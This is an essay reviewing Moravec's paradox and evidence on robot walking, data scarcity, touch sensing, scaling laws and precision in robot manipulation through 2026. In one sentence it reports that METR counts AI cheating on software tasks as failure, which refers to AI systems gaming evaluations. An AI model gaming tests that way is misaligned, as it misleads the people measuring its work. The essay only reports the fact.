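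Moravec thought that faster computers would close this gap. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) argues that AI tends to improve as fast as researchers get better hardware. In his 1988 book, he expected humanlike performance from a $10,000 computer within forty years, or by about 2028, and his 1991 essay also gives a timetable. People who cite him to show that machines can never acquire these skills are therefore citing him for a view he didn't hold.

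| Period | What Moravec expected of robots | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | Cross rough ground and stairs safely, and handle most objects | Still unreliable |
| 2010–2020 | Adjust their behaviour in response to "pleasure" and "pain" signals | Common, but mostly in a developer's simulator |
| 2020–2030 | Practise a task in simulation before doing it | Standard for walking |
| 2030–2040 | Combine these skills with a program that reasons | Language models already plan short tasks in demonstrations |

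Moravec was too optimistic about stairs and objects by at least 16 years. He also listed neural networks among the fads of the 1980s, and expected the first general-purpose robots to have wheels because legs used too much power. But he described a robot practising in simulation, with each collision making it less likely to repeat the mistake. Robots now learn to walk in a similar way.

### Erdil's version of the argument

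A skill's age can't fully explain how hard it is for machines. Animals have communicated for a very long time, yet computers exchange information much faster than people do. Ege Erdil used this example against Moravec in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Epoch AI, 2024) and proposed a fuller explanation, which he called speculative.

Erdil starts with how little the genome can store. The brain has about 100 trillion connections between nerve cells, and recording their strengths at one byte each would take 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which Erdil puts at 400 megabytes. Each pair is one of four possibilities and so holds two bits, which gives about 750 megabytes before compression. Even that is more than 100,000 times too small, so evolution can't have encoded the connections in the genome. It could only shape the brain's general layout, some basic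 instincts and how the brain learns during a lifetime.

Erdil estimates that the brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ operations a second, or between 10²³ and 10²⁵ by the age of 30. The leading AI systems of 2024 already used at least as much computation and far more data. He concluded that where people still did better, the brain must have a better way of learning. He expects this for skills that are old and greatly improved an animal's chances of leaving descendants. Sight and movement meet both conditions. Reasoning is too recent. Communication is old, but being good at it brings little advantage among animals that are bad at it.

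Long selection should also leave little variation between people. Nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as another person's, but one mathematician may easily be ten times as productive as another. Erdil thinks that people judge a task's difficulty by how much they differ in their ability to do it, which is why chess seems harder than controlling one's muscles. His rough rule is that the further the best people are ahead of the average after equal training, the sooner machines should be able to take over the task.

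The genome calculation is convincing, but it doesn't show how long the brain's advantage will last. Developers can make up for a worse learning method with more data and computing power, as Erdil accepts. His argument therefore implies a delay that depends largely on how easily a field can get data, which makes it similar to the supervision reply.

In December 2024 Erdil predicted that software engineering and the reasoning parts of mathematics and research, including AI research, would be automated early. He expected the same for novels, music, digital art and parts of senior management. He thought the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons would be automated later.

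He was right about mathematics, as the FrontierMath scores show. AI has also improved quickly at software, even when METR counts cheating as failure. Neither prediction was especially bold, since OpenAI previewed o3 the same month. The record in AI research is mixed. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could do the engineering but could not write an acceptable paper. AI has not automated manual trades so far. The newsletter Understanding AI (2026) quotes a founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence as saying that even picking up a Coke can is very difficult for a robot.

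These results don't show that evolution is the reason. Mathematics and programming are recent skills, but they also have automatic checks, so the supervision reply predicts the same early success. The two explanations lead to different predictions for recent skills that lack a check and ancient skills that have a good training signal. Open-ended research is a recent skill without a check, and the agents did badly at it. Walking is an ancient skill for which developers can write a good training signal.

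### Narayanan's objection

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Narayanan argues that nobody has ever tested the pattern on a fair sample of tasks. His examples fall into four groups.

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | Noughts and crosses, judging how bright a picture is | Football |
| Hard for people | Searching the web | Predicting hit songs or share prices |

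Researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and machines, because programmers solve them routinely. They also tend to avoid tasks that are hard for both, because nobody makes progress on them. Suppose there are 400 tasks, with 100 in each box of the table. Knowing that a task is easy for people then doesn't help predict whether it is easy for machines. But anyone who looks only at the two boxes containing football and web search will find that every task is easy for either people or machines and hard for the other, solely because of how the tasks were chosen.

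Computer vision was a standard example of Moravec's paradox until neural networks improved dramatically in 2012. Narayanan points out that researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind those networks before *Mind Children* appeared, but lacked fast graphics processors. This history weakens the view that machines must master evolutionarily ancient skills last, though it fits Moravec's belief in the importance of computing power fairly well.

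Narayanan also doubts that reasoning is a separate skill. Moravec admired planning programs such as STRIPS, which could work out how to stack blocks when given exact rules. These programs failed in open-ended situations, where reasoning needs common sense, which defenders of the paradox usually count among the hard skills. If so, reasoning was easy for machines only in closed worlds such as chess.

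The objection shows that the pattern is unproven, but does not refute it. Some of the neglected tasks, such as predicting share prices, also seem irrelevant, because Moravec was comparing skills that people have and hardly anyone has that one. His argument is still useful, mainly as a warning that how easy a task feels is a poor guide to how easy it is for a machine. Success in mathematics is therefore no reason by itself to expect a robot that can clear a table. Skills that evolved long ago may also need more data or computation than recent ones. The argument does not support a fixed order of difficulty, let alone a permanent barrier.

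### Learning to walk in a simulator

Engineers used to program walking by hand, with equations that treated a robot's leg as an upside-down pendulum. In 2015 humanoid robots were still falling over constantly, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026). Most developers now train a neural network by reinforcement learning in a simulator.

1. Engineers build a virtual copy of the robot from a file that describes its parts, joints and motors.
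2. They write a reward, which is higher when the robot moves as instructed and lower when it jerks or hits the ground too much.
3. Thousands of copies try to walk at once. Many times a second, the network receives readings from a robot's joints and balance sensors and sets a target position for each joint.
4. The training program makes the better-rewarded actions more likely, often with proximal policy optimization, as for language models.
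5. As the robots improve, the ground gets rougher. The simulator also varies friction and body weight, and pushes the robots at random.
6. Engineers copy the finished network to the physical robot, usually without further training.

Designs vary, but the main part of the reward commonly has the form

r = e^(−(v − v*)² ÷ σ)

where v* is the speed the robot should reach, v is its actual speed and σ determines how strict the reward is. With a target of 1 metre a second and σ at 0.25, a robot at full speed earns 1, one at half speed earns 0.37 and one standing still earns 0.02. A clumsy walk therefore earns more than no walk, so the network gets a sign of progress long before it walks well. The parity task in the discussion of planning gives no such sign.

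The random variation in step 5, which engineers call domain randomisation, is the main defence against the sim-to-real gap. No simulator matches a real floor exactly, but if the network can cope with many different simulated floors, a real one may be just another variation. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) trained 4,096 copies of a four-legged robot at once on one graphics card, varying the friction coefficient of their feet from 0.4 to 1.1. *DAMP* (2026) trained a humanoid in five hours on cobblestones, slopes of up to 15 degrees and steps 8 to 20 centimetres high.

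Training can be even faster. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained walking controllers in 15 minutes on a single graphics card and used them on two kinds of physical humanoid. At the card's ordinary peak speed, that is roughly 10¹⁷ operations, about a millionth of Erdil's lowest estimate for the computation a human brain does by the age of 30. The comparison overstates the robot's advantage, because the brain learns a great deal besides walking. Still, it suggests that a machine can learn a skill with little computation even if the skill evolved over a very long time.

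As in image recognition, only the right kind of variety helps. In *HuMBLE* (2026), gaits that had worked well in simulation proved brittle on real ground. The robots kept their ankles too stiff and often stumbled when a foot landed at an unexpected angle. The team then gave the simulated ground a random height every 10 centimetres, starting halfway through training. The problem in *Isaac Sim-to-Real* was instead that the simulated motors initially behaved too differently from the real ones, so the researchers had to add a model of how the real motors respond.

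Ordinary reinforcement learning can fail on harder ground. *Walk the PLANC* (2026) tested a simulated humanoid on stepping stones. Trained this way, it succeeded 93% of the time on level stones of medium difficulty, 56% on harder ones and never on stones of different heights. When the training also used guidance from a physical model of walking, success reached 100% on all three. Robots that started training on the full course, without easier ground first, learned to stand still.

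This counts somewhat against the broad reading, because engineers supplied part of the solution from their knowledge of how bodies balance. But the evidence is one team's comparison of its own method with a baseline, and a different reward or longer training might have closed the gap. The broad reading fits the evidence from ordinary ground much better. Engineers still design the rewards and the sequence of terrains, but they no longer program the robots' steps. Scott Kuindersma, who worked for many years on the Atlas robot at Boston Dynamics, told Quanta Magazine that the pendulum model had "gone by the wayside".

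Better motors also contributed. Sangbae Kim of MIT, who developed springier electric motors that can absorb a blow, says the robots of ten years ago broke when a learned controller made a mistake. More data and computing power could not have fixed that. Kim credits reinforcement learning with solving much of the problem of walking on two legs, but calls the hardware "the enabler".

### One controller for a thousand bodies

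A controller trained for one robot may be useless on another with longer legs. In *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025), Ai, Dai and colleagues tested whether training a controller on many bodies would solve this. They generated 1,012 virtual robots with two, four or six legs, and varied the size of the limbs, the number of knees and how far the joints could bend.

Reinforcement learning first produced a separate expert for each body. This took five days on 160 graphics cards, with more than 2 trillion simulated steps. If each step lasted a fiftieth of a second, the robots practised for more than 1,200 years in total. The team then recorded the experts for 817 of the bodies and trained a single network to copy them, giving it a description of each robot's joints so that it could adjust to different bodies. This second stage is imitation learning, but the 2 billion examples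 came from a program instead of human demonstrations, so the lack of naturally occurring supervision didn't matter.

The team tested the network on bodies it had never controlled. Within a single type of robot, training on all the training bodies instead of 5% of them could double the reward. The improvement levelled off at about 100 bodies for robots with four or six legs but continued for humanoids, which are less stable. Adding more recordings of the same few bodies soon stopped helping, much as extra demonstrations in the same rooms stopped helping robots with grippers.

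The same network then controlled two physical robots without further training. A four-legged one walked over grass, gravel and cobblestones, and when the team restricted one of its knees, it limped but stayed upright. A humanoid walked less well, on a flat laboratory floor. Adapting to a restricted knee is good evidence against brittleness. But all the training took place on flat ground and the robots had no cameras, so they reacted to the ground rather than choosing where to step. Ai and colleagues speak of scaling laws, but their main evidence is a rising curve, and they give no formula for predicting how many bodies a given level of reliability requires.

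### Fast on a track, unreliable on stairs

On 25 August 2026 a humanoid called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, faster than Usain Bolt's human record of 9.58. The next day a robot won the final in 8.64 seconds, according to Reuters' *Robot Olympics ends with humanoid's 8.64-second 100m* (2026). Understanding AI gives the best time at the previous year's games as more than 20 seconds, while Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s* (2026) gives it as "over 12". Robots have also become faster over long distances. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026) reports that in April one steered itself through a half-marathon in 50 minutes 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human record.

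Balancing on two legs at that speed is a real achievement that few people in 2015 would have expected so soon, but it is weak evidence that the problem of walking is solved. Global Times' *Chinese humanoid robot Tiangong breaks 100m record again with 8.86-second sprint* reports that the developers built Tiangong Ultra specifically for track and field events and gave this year's version better joints and a lighter body, so some of the gain came from mechanical design. After the 8.86-second run, the robot hit a padded barrier behind the finish and fell. In CNA's *Chinese humanoid robot sets new 100m sprint record at Beijing Games*, the engineer Dennis Hong says the fall raises harder questions, such as whether robots can stop safely, notice unexpected obstacles and recover from mistakes.

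Stairs and doorways are a better test of everyday use. In March 2026 Quanta Magazine asked Kuindersma and Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics whether their best-known robots could handle any set of stairs or any doorway. "Not reliably," said Hurst, whose company makes the humanoid Digit. Kuindersma didn't think the problem was "totally solved" for Atlas.

"Any set of stairs" is a demanding standard, and the magazine's writer thinks the robots could probably manage a particular staircase. But a robot that climbs some stairs and fails on others is still brittle. It must also be very reliable, because falls can cause harm. A robot that misjudged one stair in a thousand would make a mistake about once every 67 flights of 15 stairs, which is too often for a machine carrying boxes past people.

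Some researchers are more positive. *Kinematics-Aware Multi-Policy Reinforcement Learning for Force-Capable Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (2025) describes learned walking in humanoids as having "matured significantly", and cites robots that climb stairs, jump and do parkour. That judgement would be more convincing if companies published failure rates from daily work, as Waymo does for its cars. Learning seems to have largely cured brittleness on level and moderately rough ground, but it has not yet done so on stairs in general.

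### Why the ground is easier to simulate than objects

A walking robot mostly has to predict its own body, which its makers have already measured. Brian Machado, who runs the robotics company Bracket Bot, told Understanding AI that "the floor doesn't do anything." The ground stays still, and a few numbers for its height, friction and bounce describe most of its effect on a foot. A simulator can easily vary all of them. Ai and colleagues chose walking without cameras for their experiment partly because the gap between simulation and reality is small when the simulator doesn't have to produce realistic pictures. A small error in the simulation also does little harm if the robot can correct its balance at the next step.

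An object moves when the robot touches it, and may change shape. A pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water all respond differently to the same grip, so a simulator needs a different model for each. Force also matters more than it does in walking. Most learned controllers choose joint positions and leave the resulting force largely to the motors. That is usually good enough for a foot on a floor, but a hand that closes a few millimetres too far can break an egg. Opening a door combines these difficulties with walking, because the robot has to turn a handle and keep its balance while the door pushes back.

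Evolutionary age doesn't explain why robots are better at walking than at handling objects. Animals walked on land hundreds of millions of years before primates developed grasping hands, so by Moravec's argument walking should be the harder of the two. Walking on two legs is only a few million years old, so it should also be easier for robots than walking on four, but it has been harder.

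## Robot hands and the shortage of data

Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) attributes the trouble with robot hands to missing data. People write a lot about mathematics, but nobody posts instructions for moving an arm while scrubbing a greasy pan, because everyone knows how to do it and hardly anyone could describe it. This is the supervision reply applied to hands. If that reply is right, robots should improve as people record more hands at work.

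### The 100,000-year gap

In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025), Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, compared robot recordings with the text and images used to train large vision-language models. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view all of that text and those images. The largest set of robot recordings reported by August 2025 was about one year long, and many people and robots had worked for nearly a year to make it. At that rate, Goldberg wrote, a general-purpose robot with as much training data as ChatGPT would arrive in 100,000 years.

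The size of the estimate is easy to check. Meta trained its Llama 3 language models on about 15 trillion tokens. If a token is three-quarters of a word and a person reads 240 words a minute, reading them all without a break takes

15 trillion × 0.75 ÷ 240 ≈ 47 billion minutes

or about 89,000 years.

The arrival date was meant to provoke, since nobody expects the rate of collection to stay the same. In November 2025 the robotics company Generalist claimed to be adding more than 10,000 hours of recordings a week (*GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*). By April 2026 it had half a million hours, or about 57 years. At 10,000 hours a week, collecting 100,000 years of recordings would still take about 1,700 years.

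Most public datasets are much smaller. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) combined 23 of them to get 6,692 hours of robot movement, some of it simulated. Goldberg's own company, Ambi Robotics, has collected far more from machines that sort parcels.

| Collection | Hours | Years without a break | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data of a vision-language model (Goldberg's estimate) | about 880 million | 100,000 | Text and images |
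| YouTube (Goldberg's estimate) | about 310 million | 35,000 | Video without movement data |
| Generalist, April 2026 | 500,000 | 57 | People wearing recording devices |
| Ambi Robotics, over four years | about 190,000 | 22 | Robots sorting parcels |
| Public datasets combined by Zholus and colleagues | 6,692 | 0.8 | Robots doing many tasks |

Hours of reading and hours of robot recording are hard to compare. An hour of reading covers about 14,000 words, and most sentences differ from the ones before. An hour of robot recording contains far more raw data, often with 50 measurements a second from every joint, but each measurement is nearly the same as the last. If the robot folds the same towel sixty times, most of the hour is repetition. However, very little of the text on the web would help anyone control a hand. The figures also count different kinds of data. Goldberg wanted video paired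 with a robot's own motion commands, a definition that excludes all of Generalist's 57 years of data from people at work.

The gap also doesn't show how much data a robot needs. A ten-year-old has been awake for roughly 50,000 hours and can tie shoelaces, peel an orange and find a coin in a pocket. Generalist already has about ten times as many hours of recordings, slightly more than the waking time of an 80-year life. Children have a sense of touch and choose what to practise, and if Erdil is right, they also have a better way of learning. A robot may therefore need much more data than a child, but nobody knows whether that means a thousand years of recordings or a million.

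### The debate over data and models

In May 2025, Goldberg moderated a debate at a robotics conference on whether data will solve robotics. *Science Robotics* published a summary that August, and MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* reports both sides.

Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake of MIT argued for training robots on data. Rus said that physical equations work well in controlled settings but fail outside them, and that no such equations describe folding laundry or working safely beside a person. Tedrake described a two-armed robot that had learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. As his team added demonstrations of more tasks, the robot began to recover from its own mistakes. Engineers had previously had to program this ability.

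Leslie Kaelbling, Aude Billard and Frank Park argued for models, meaning mathematical descriptions of how bodies and forces behave. Kaelbling warned of systems that "work, until they suddenly don't". Billard argued that robotics differs from vision and language because real data are scarce, simulators are limited and tasks vary endlessly, so scaling up without any structure would produce brittle robots. Animesh Garg wanted to combine models with learning from data. In his examples, robots trained only on raw data struggled with unusual cases that a physical model could have predicted.

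Billard's point about the scarcity of data is strong, but speech and photographs also vary endlessly, and learning coped with that. Tedrake's apple example is the right kind of evidence against her because it shows a robot recovering from mistakes, which brittle systems fail to do. One example from a talk can't show how often robots recover, though.

The two sides disagreed less than the debate's title suggests. Tedrake expects robots to need both data and models, and thinks that solving robotics may take decades. Goldberg accepts Sutton's view that general learning methods will eventually work best. In the meantime, he wants engineers to combine them with older methods, such as software that calculates which joint angles will bring a gripper to a given point. Robots built this way could become reliable enough to earn money, and would collect data while they worked. Ambi uses this approach.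 Its machines still drop a parcel a few times an hour, and a person then helps.

Goldberg has a commercial interest in that plan, but it is still a fair challenge to the broad reading. The hand-written geometry will have been a temporary aid if parcel robots can later do without it; otherwise, part of the cure will have come from engineers' knowledge of mechanics.

### Substitutes for natural data

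In remote operation, a person moves a copy of the robot's arm or a pair of hand controllers, and the robot follows. This produces the recordings that imitation learning needs. *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, an essay on the debate, credits much of the recent boom to ALOHA, a cheap two-armed system for remote operation. A mobile ALOHA kit costs a little over $30,000, about as much as a single laboratory arm did a few years earlier.

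Every hour of remote operation still occupies both a robot and a skilled person. The operator feels little or nothing of what the robot touches and often can only open and close its fingers. In IEEE Spectrum, the roboticist Benjie Holson estimated from videos that robots were working to within about 1 to 3 centimetres, which is precise enough for handling towels but not keys. A robot that only copies recordings of remote operation is also unlikely to outperform its operator.

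People can move faster and more naturally when they record demonstrations without a robot, using hand-held grippers or wearable devices that track their hands. The devices are cheap enough to send to thousands of homes and workplaces. But the recordings leave out the robot, whose weight and motors affect how it moves and whose arm can't reach everywhere a person's can. A two-fingered gripper also records only what two fingers can do. Generalist first trains its models on recordings of people, then adds about an hour of robot data for each task.

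Ordinary video is much more plentiful, but its flat images don't give the exact path of each finger. The hand often hides the point of contact, and a firm grip can look the same as a gentle one. Goldberg doesn't expect computers to recover precise finger movements from such video in the foreseeable future. A model can still learn from video what a folded shirt looks like, though not how hard to pull the cloth.

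The sim-to-real gap is much wider for handling objects than for walking. According to Goldberg, an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

Practice on the real robot avoids these mismatches, because the robot learns from its own body and from real objects. But attempts are slow, things break, and somebody has to put the objects back. The robot also needs some early successes to learn from.

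In *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (2017), Aravind Rajeswaran, Vikash Kumar and colleagues studied how a simulated hand with 24 movable joints could learn to pick up a hammer and drive a nail into a board. When they rewarded the hand only for driving the nail, and it began with random movements, it never learned the task. Random movements rarely earn such a reward. If success required five lucky movements in a row, each with a 1% chance, it would come once in 10 billion attempts on average.

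The team then gave the hand 25 demonstrations that people had recorded in virtual reality. It reached 90% success after about six hours of simulated practice. A reward for intermediate steps, such as lifting the hammer, also worked but took about 50 hours. A few demonstrations can therefore save many hours of practice, because they bring the learner close enough to success to learn from its own attempts, as pretraining on text does for reasoning models.

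Robots at work could supply practice data for years at no extra cost. But Goldberg notes that general-purpose robots need recordings of many different tasks, and no general-purpose robots exist to make those recordings. Factories have thousands of robots, but most repeat the same weld or paint the same spot, and their owners save little of the data.

### The missing sense of touch

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks most of these recordings leave out the most important information, touch. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks (2025) argues that no amount of spending on present methods will give humanoid robots skilled hands. Companies such as Figure and Tesla plan to train the robots on video of people at work. Tesla's workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras, which record where the fingers go but not what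 they feel. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch alone, according to Fortune (2025).

Brooks accepts that learning transformed speech recognition, image recognition and language, but he argues that engineers had first chosen the right input. Before a speech recogniser receives a sound, software has usually divided it into frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers developed when they studied which parts of a voice a listener needs. He says image recognition had similar help from convolutional networks, which are designed to look for the same patterns in every part of a picture. Engineers have not yet agreed on what to record for touch.

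The argument is weaker for images than for speech. Vision transformers, which Google researchers introduced in 2020, have much less of this built-in structure but match convolutional networks when trained on enough pictures. However, a network of any design can learn only from the information it receives.

Results since the essay appeared suggest that robots can do more without touch than Brooks expected. Holson, who works with him at the warehouse-robot company Robust.AI, had chosen a list of household challenges partly because they seemed to need touch or unusual precision. He told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" robots that rely on vision and simple grippers. Physical Intelligence's robots had done many of the tasks, and when he visited the company he learned that they had no force sensors. Such robots can still get some information about contact, because a camera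 can show cloth stretching and the joint readings show when a gripper has stopped closing.

This shows that robots don't need touch for every delicate task, but they may still need it to be reliable. Some of the strongest supporters of learning from data agree with Brooks about sensors. Tedrake thinks that success will require sensors for force and touch, and volunteers in Rus's laboratory wear equipment that records fingertip pressure while they cook. If training on such recordings makes robots reliable, Brooks will have been right that today's datasets are inadequate, though too pessimistic about learning.

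### Generalist's claims about scale

The boldest evidence for scale comes from Generalist, which ran all the tests described here itself, on tasks it chose. For GEN-0, its model of November 2025, the company reported a power law:

L(D) = (D꜀ ÷ D)^α

Here L is the error in predicting the next movement on a given task, D is the number of recorded action sequences in pretraining, and D꜀ and α are constants fitted to that task. Under the formula, the error approaches zero as D grows. That can't hold forever, because even a skilled person doesn't fold a shirt the same way twice, so some error will always remain. A model can also predict movements well on average and still drop the object. But Generalist reports that success on physical robots also rose with the amount of pretraining, in comparisons where the evaluators didn't know which model they were watching.

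Model size mattered as well. Generalist's models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped benefiting from more data, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. The company connects this with Moravec's paradox, because researchers had seen language models stall this way only at around 10 million parameters. It may be right, but the data and designs differ too much for a direct comparison. It is safer to conclude that a team testing only small models could wrongly decide that more data has stopped helping.

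GEN-1 followed in April 2026, with more data and about an hour of robot recordings for each task.

| Task | Without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum cleaner | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding a box | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing a phone | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The difference between the first two columns is good evidence for pretraining, if Generalist's figures are right. The change from GEN-0 to GEN-1 is weaker evidence about scale, because the company also added reinforcement learning, human guidance and new methods of running the model. Generalist acknowledges that not every task it tried reached 99%.

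The long demonstrations differ in how much they prove. GEN-1 folded 86 T-shirts in a row without help. By the arithmetic used for road deaths, that is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3.5%. It also packed blocks 1,800 times in a row, which puts its failure rate on that task below about 0.17%. These results are impressive for a learned system, but they come from repeated tasks in a prepared place, where factory robots have been reliable for decades.

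Generalist reports in *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* that its GEN-1.5 model, announced in August 2026, can attempt a new task after watching one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, without any further training. It succeeded 59% of the time on average across ten tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet. After ten small adjustments to its parameters, using five minutes of recordings, it succeeded 83% of the time. A demonstration from a simulator sometimes worked too, although the model had never trained on simulated data.

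If the result holds up elsewhere, it weakens the supervision reply considerably, because a robot would no longer need hundreds of recordings of every task. But the tasks were short and simple, and Generalist says that skills learned from one demonstration are more brittle than those it trains in the usual way. With a 59% success rate on each task, a robot would complete five in a row about 7% of the time. With an 83% rate, it would do so about 39% of the time.

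### Unfamiliar tasks and unfamiliar robots

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed account of how robots handle new tasks. Physical Intelligence built the model, which has about 5 billion parameters, on a Google model that had already learned from pictures and text. It often succeeded more than 90% of the time on tasks in its training data, but succeeded 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks, or on familiar tasks with a robot that had never done them. Failures were thus at least two to four times as common, but a robot that only replayed its training recordings would have failed nearly every time.

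In the hardest comparison, the team recorded shirt folding on a small two-armed robot, then tested π0.7 on a pair of larger, heavier industrial arms. The model succeeded 80% of the time. Ten expert operators, who knew the small robot well but had never folded shirts with the large one, succeeded 80.6% of the time on their first attempts. Operators of the small robot had tilted the gripper, but the model gripped the cloth from directly above, which suited the larger arms. This difference is good evidence that the model had learned more than a fixed sequence of movements.

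Part of the improvement came from better descriptions of the data, as with DALL-E 3's captions. Developers often discard clumsy recordings, because a model that copies both good and bad attempts ends up performing somewhere in between. The π0.7 team kept them and labelled each one with its speed, a quality score and any mistakes. When the robot is at work, it is instructed to perform at the highest quality and make no mistakes. In a laundry experiment, the team trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the recordings, and on all of them. Performance kept improving as worse recordings were added if the models were trained with the labels, but could decline if they weren't.

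The variety of the data also mattered. Removing the fifth of the robot data with the most varied tasks hurt performance on short, unfamiliar tasks much more than removing a random fifth did. The same pattern appeared with pictures and with hand-held grippers, so it is one of the more dependable similarities between robotics and the past successes.

π0.7 was also less attached to habit than its predecessors. In the training data, robots always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. When Ai and colleagues asked for the reverse, the older models mostly carried on as usual, much as vision models counted four legs on a five-legged dog. π0.7 followed the new instruction far more often.

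Longer tasks showed its limits. According to Physical Intelligence's announcement of *π0.7* (2026), the robot completed only part of the job when asked to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, but did much better when a person coached it through each step in words. The team could then train another model on those instructions to replace the coach. The task was also not entirely new, since the company searched its data and found two recordings of robots closing air fryers, plus some related ones from a public dataset.

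Coaching works because π0.7 can already carry out most of the individual steps. SayCan, an earlier project at Google, used a language model to choose a robot's next action. *Maybe Data Really is All You Need* reports that the robot's skills worked only in certain settings and were hard to combine. A language model can tell a robot to open a drawer, but the robot must also have learned how drawers behave when pulled.

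Some evidence for scale now rests on public data. In October 2026, Zholus and colleagues released RoboJEPA, a set of models that predict what a robot's cameras will show after a given movement. To act, the robot imagines the results of many possible movements and chooses those that should bring it closest to a picture of the goal. The prediction error followed

L(C) = A × C^(α − γ ln C) + E

where C is the computing power used in training, E is the floor, and the other letters are fitted constants. If γ is zero, this is an ordinary power law with a floor. Larger models were also better at grasping, lifting and moving objects with a real arm. Those with at least 2 billion parameters kept hold of an object after grasping it, while smaller ones often let go by accident.

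The paper measures success at basic actions, not household work. The team released its models and code, so other researchers can check the result. In the same month, Physical Intelligence opened a test service that lets outside developers adapt its latest models to their own robots.

### Holson's household challenges

In 2025 Holson published fifteen tasks for robots that most eight-year-olds can do, with bronze, silver and gold medals in each of five categories. The tasks included using a key, turning a sock inside out and washing a greasy pan. A company could win a medal with a single video, so a medal shows that a robot can do the task but not how often it succeeds.

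In December 2025, Physical Intelligence adapted an earlier model, π0.6, to the challenges, using less than nine hours of new recordings for most tasks. It claimed gold in three categories and silver in the other two. On average across the tasks, the robots succeeded 52% of the time and completed 72% of the steps. A similar model that had not been pretrained on robot data never succeeded and completed only 9% of the steps.

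The comparison shows that experience with other tasks helps a great deal, as the broad reading predicts. But a robot that fails at half of its attempts to use a key or make a sandwich is far from ready for ordinary use. Some of the obstacles were mechanical, and more data would not have removed them. The company's gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and couldn't peel an orange without a tool.

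Companies completed nearly all of Benjie Holson's earlier robot tasks within three months, about fifteen months sooner than he expected. He then set fifteen harder ones in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, including catching a thrown egg, opening a granola bar, putting a cover on a duvet, sorting a hand of playing cards and hammering a nail. Several need speed, force or fingers that move separately, which the earlier tasks mostly didn't.

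A few tasks from the first list had still not been done when Holson wrote the second, including hanging up a dress shirt and peeling an orange without a tool. GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026) reports a Chinese company's claim that its robot peeled an orange by hand in April. No medal from the second list seems to have been widely reported. Humanoids broke sprint records at the August 2026 games but struggled to hammer nails, according to Nature's *'Robot Olympics' reveal humanoids' rapid progress — and flaws* (2026), although a simulated hand had learned to hammer nails nine years earlier.

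### The price of precision

Many useful tasks need more precision than folding laundry. *The Curse of Precision* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much more data this takes. In a simulator, a robot arm learned by imitation to push a square peg into a square hole and to stack one slender block on another. The researchers varied the gap around the peg and the width of the blocks, and trained more than 100 models. At each level of precision, failures fell as a power law in the number of demonstrations. The table gives the fitted exponents for both tasks and the extra data they imply.

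| Gap around the peg, or half the block's width | Peg: exponent | Peg: data needed to halve failures | Blocks: exponent | Blocks: data needed to halve failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 0.72 | 2.6 times | 0.26 | 14 times |
| 7 mm | 0.58 | 3.3 times | 0.16 | 76 times |
| 6 mm | 0.49 | 4.1 times | 0.12 | about 320 times |
| 5 mm | 0.35 | 7.2 times | 0.11 | about 550 times |
| 4 mm | 0.19 | 38 times | 0.06 | about 100,000 times |

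The peg task improves more with added data than speech or image recognition did when the gap is 10 mm, but much less when it is 4 mm. The fitted lines imply that 90% success would take about 28,000 demonstrations at 10 mm and about 220 million at 4 mm. The 4 mm figure is a huge extrapolation, but nobody could collect anything close to that many demonstrations by remote operation. Factory work and door locks usually involve gaps smaller than 4 mm.

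Xu and colleagues summarise the pattern with a second formula. For a given success rate, the number of demonstrations N depends on the required precision P as

ln N = m ÷ (P − c) + n

where m and n are fitted constants and c is the finest precision the system can reach. As P approaches c, the data needed grows without limit. In the main peg experiment c was 2.35 mm.

That limit depends on the whole system, including the robot's sensors and the program that demonstrates the task. When the team removed the robot's wrist camera, c rose to 3.85 mm. It fell to 1.27 mm when the demonstrations came from a program that pushed the peg straight in. The original program had paused at the edge of the hole to correct its aim, so the robot saw nearly identical images followed by different movements. The direct program failed about half the time at 5 mm, but the team kept only its successful attempts, which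 gave the robot clearer examples to copy.

This supports Brooks's general point that learning depends on what the robot can sense, although the improvement came from a camera rather than touch. It also counts against the strict reading, because a better view or clearer demonstrations achieved gains that a practical amount of extra data could not.

The exact form of the precision law is less certain than the trend. The team tested only five gaps, none below 4 mm, so every estimate of c lies outside the measured range. Each point came from a single training run, and some of the demonstration counts used for the curve were extrapolated. Xu and colleagues also found no clear scaling law on a third task, rolling a ball to a target, until they used a larger network. This fits Generalist's claim that the benefit of more data may not show up in small models.

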